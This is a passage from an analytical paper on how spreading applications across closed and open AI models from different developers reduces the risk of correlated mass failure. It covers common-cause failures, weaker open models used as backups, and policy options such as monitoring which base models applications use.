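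The threshold also exaggerates the weakness of the closed market, because its largest developer serves exactly half of the applications. If the shares were 49%, 31% and 20%, the chance of losing at least half would fall from 10.9% to 2.8%. The concentration index is less sensitive to small changes in share. By that measure, the closed market is equivalent to about 2.6 equal suppliers, the open market to 1.9 and an even split between the two markets to 4.3. The index ignores inheritance, but it supports the conclusion that the even split spreads risk better than either market alone.

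Most of the improvement comes from having six separate suppliers. If all six were closed and had the same shares as in the even split, the chance of losing half the applications would be about 2.3%, close to the 1.4% with open models. Open release matters mainly because it may be the easiest way to get more suppliers, since firms can use open models without waiting for another company to build a worldwide service. It adds suppliers only if the open developers are different from the closed ones, and Google and OpenAI supply both kinds of model.

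### When one cause reaches every model

The scenario assumed that models fail independently, but corrupted web text or a widely copied training method could affect all of them. To include this, keep each model's total risk at 10% a year and suppose that a common cause with probability c accounts for part of it. Each model's separate risk a then satisfies

c + (1 − c)a = 0.1.

If the common cause occurs, every closed application and 90% of the open ones fail. If it does not, the earlier calculation applies with *a* in place of 0.1.

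| Yearly chance of the common cause | Closed market loses at least half | Even split loses at least half (h = 0.9) | Gain from the mixture, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 1.4% | 9.5 |
| 2% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If the common cause accounts for a fifth of each model's risk, about a fifth of the gain disappears, and if it accounts for half, about half does.

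Nobody knows the right value of c. Error rates on test questions can't be used to estimate it, because they don't measure serious failures per year, and Jo and colleagues found that the correlations between them depend on the analyst's baseline.

Some common causes of failure affect only closed models or only open ones. A government order against every closed developer would stop the whole closed market but only half of the mixed one. A flaw in hosting software such as vLLM could do the same to an open market. The mixed market limits the damage from both, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

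### What if open models are worse?

The calculation also assumed that open models fail no more often than closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable systems and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and *Beyond the Binary* gives a similar figure. That gap may hardly matter for a chatbot that answers delivery questions, but it matters more for a coding agent, because a small difference in ability can decide whether it finishes a long task.

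Suppose the open models are twice as likely to have a serious failure, with a 20% chance each year. In the even split with h at 0.9, the chance of losing at least half of all applications rises from 1.4% to 3.2%, still far below the closed market's 10.9%. But the average share of applications that fail in a year rises to 14%, compared with 10% in the closed market. Society would have fewer mass failures, while individual firms would get worse service, so few would choose this arrangement.

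A weaker model is more useful as a backup than as a main model, because the firm uses it only in an emergency. Suppose the closed developer with half the market fails, and all its customers have an open backup that can do 80% of their work acceptably. The failure would then stop 10% of the market's work instead of 50%. The remaining work would be the hardest, and firms that depend on it would need a backup from another leading closed developer.

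The way open models catch up with leading ones may also make them less independent. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that developers routinely fine-tune open models on the outputs of a few leading ones. Volunteers have done this with open models from five developers, using text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. The paper raises the concern that fine-tuning this way passes on the leading model's exploitable weaknesses along with its abilities. If so, when a firm keeps one of these models as a backup for Claude, the same attack might work on both. Backups not trained on the main model's output would be safer, though they may be less capable.

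### A mixed system

These results favour a market with both closed and open models, provided that they come from different developers. In the working draft *AI Security Policy*, ekr (2026) reaches a similar view by considering whom users must trust. People who use a hosted model must trust the provider with their data and trust its answers. Running a model locally lets them keep their data, but the model may still behave maliciously if whoever trained it was untrustworthy. ekr therefore considers it critical to have both kinds from trusted providers.

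With the invented shares, moving a fifth of the applications to open models gives most of the benefit. The closed market alone has the equivalent of 2.6 equal suppliers. This rises to 3.8 when a fifth of the applications use open models, peaks at about 4.5 when roughly 41% do, and falls to 4.3 when half do. A government that wanted to spread the risk could therefore concentrate on keeping good open alternatives available, without trying to persuade most firms to use them.

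In 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting open weights, accepting or promoting openness, and monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions at that time. Monitoring for correlated failure would need something like a register of the base models that applications use.

Misuse may be a reason to restrict some open models even if they spread the risk of failure. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They made this judgment before Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to cybersecurity partners. If governments restricted the release of only the most capable models, smaller open models could still serve as backups for ordinary applications.

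A loss of trust may reduce the benefit further. Suppose that firms in the evenly split market stopped trusting the developer of the largest open family. If its users moved to the three closed developers in proportion to their size, the number of equal suppliers would fall from 4.3 to about 3.5. If they moved to the two smaller open families instead, again in proportion to size, the number would stay at about 4.3. They could do that only if those models were good enough to replace the leading one.
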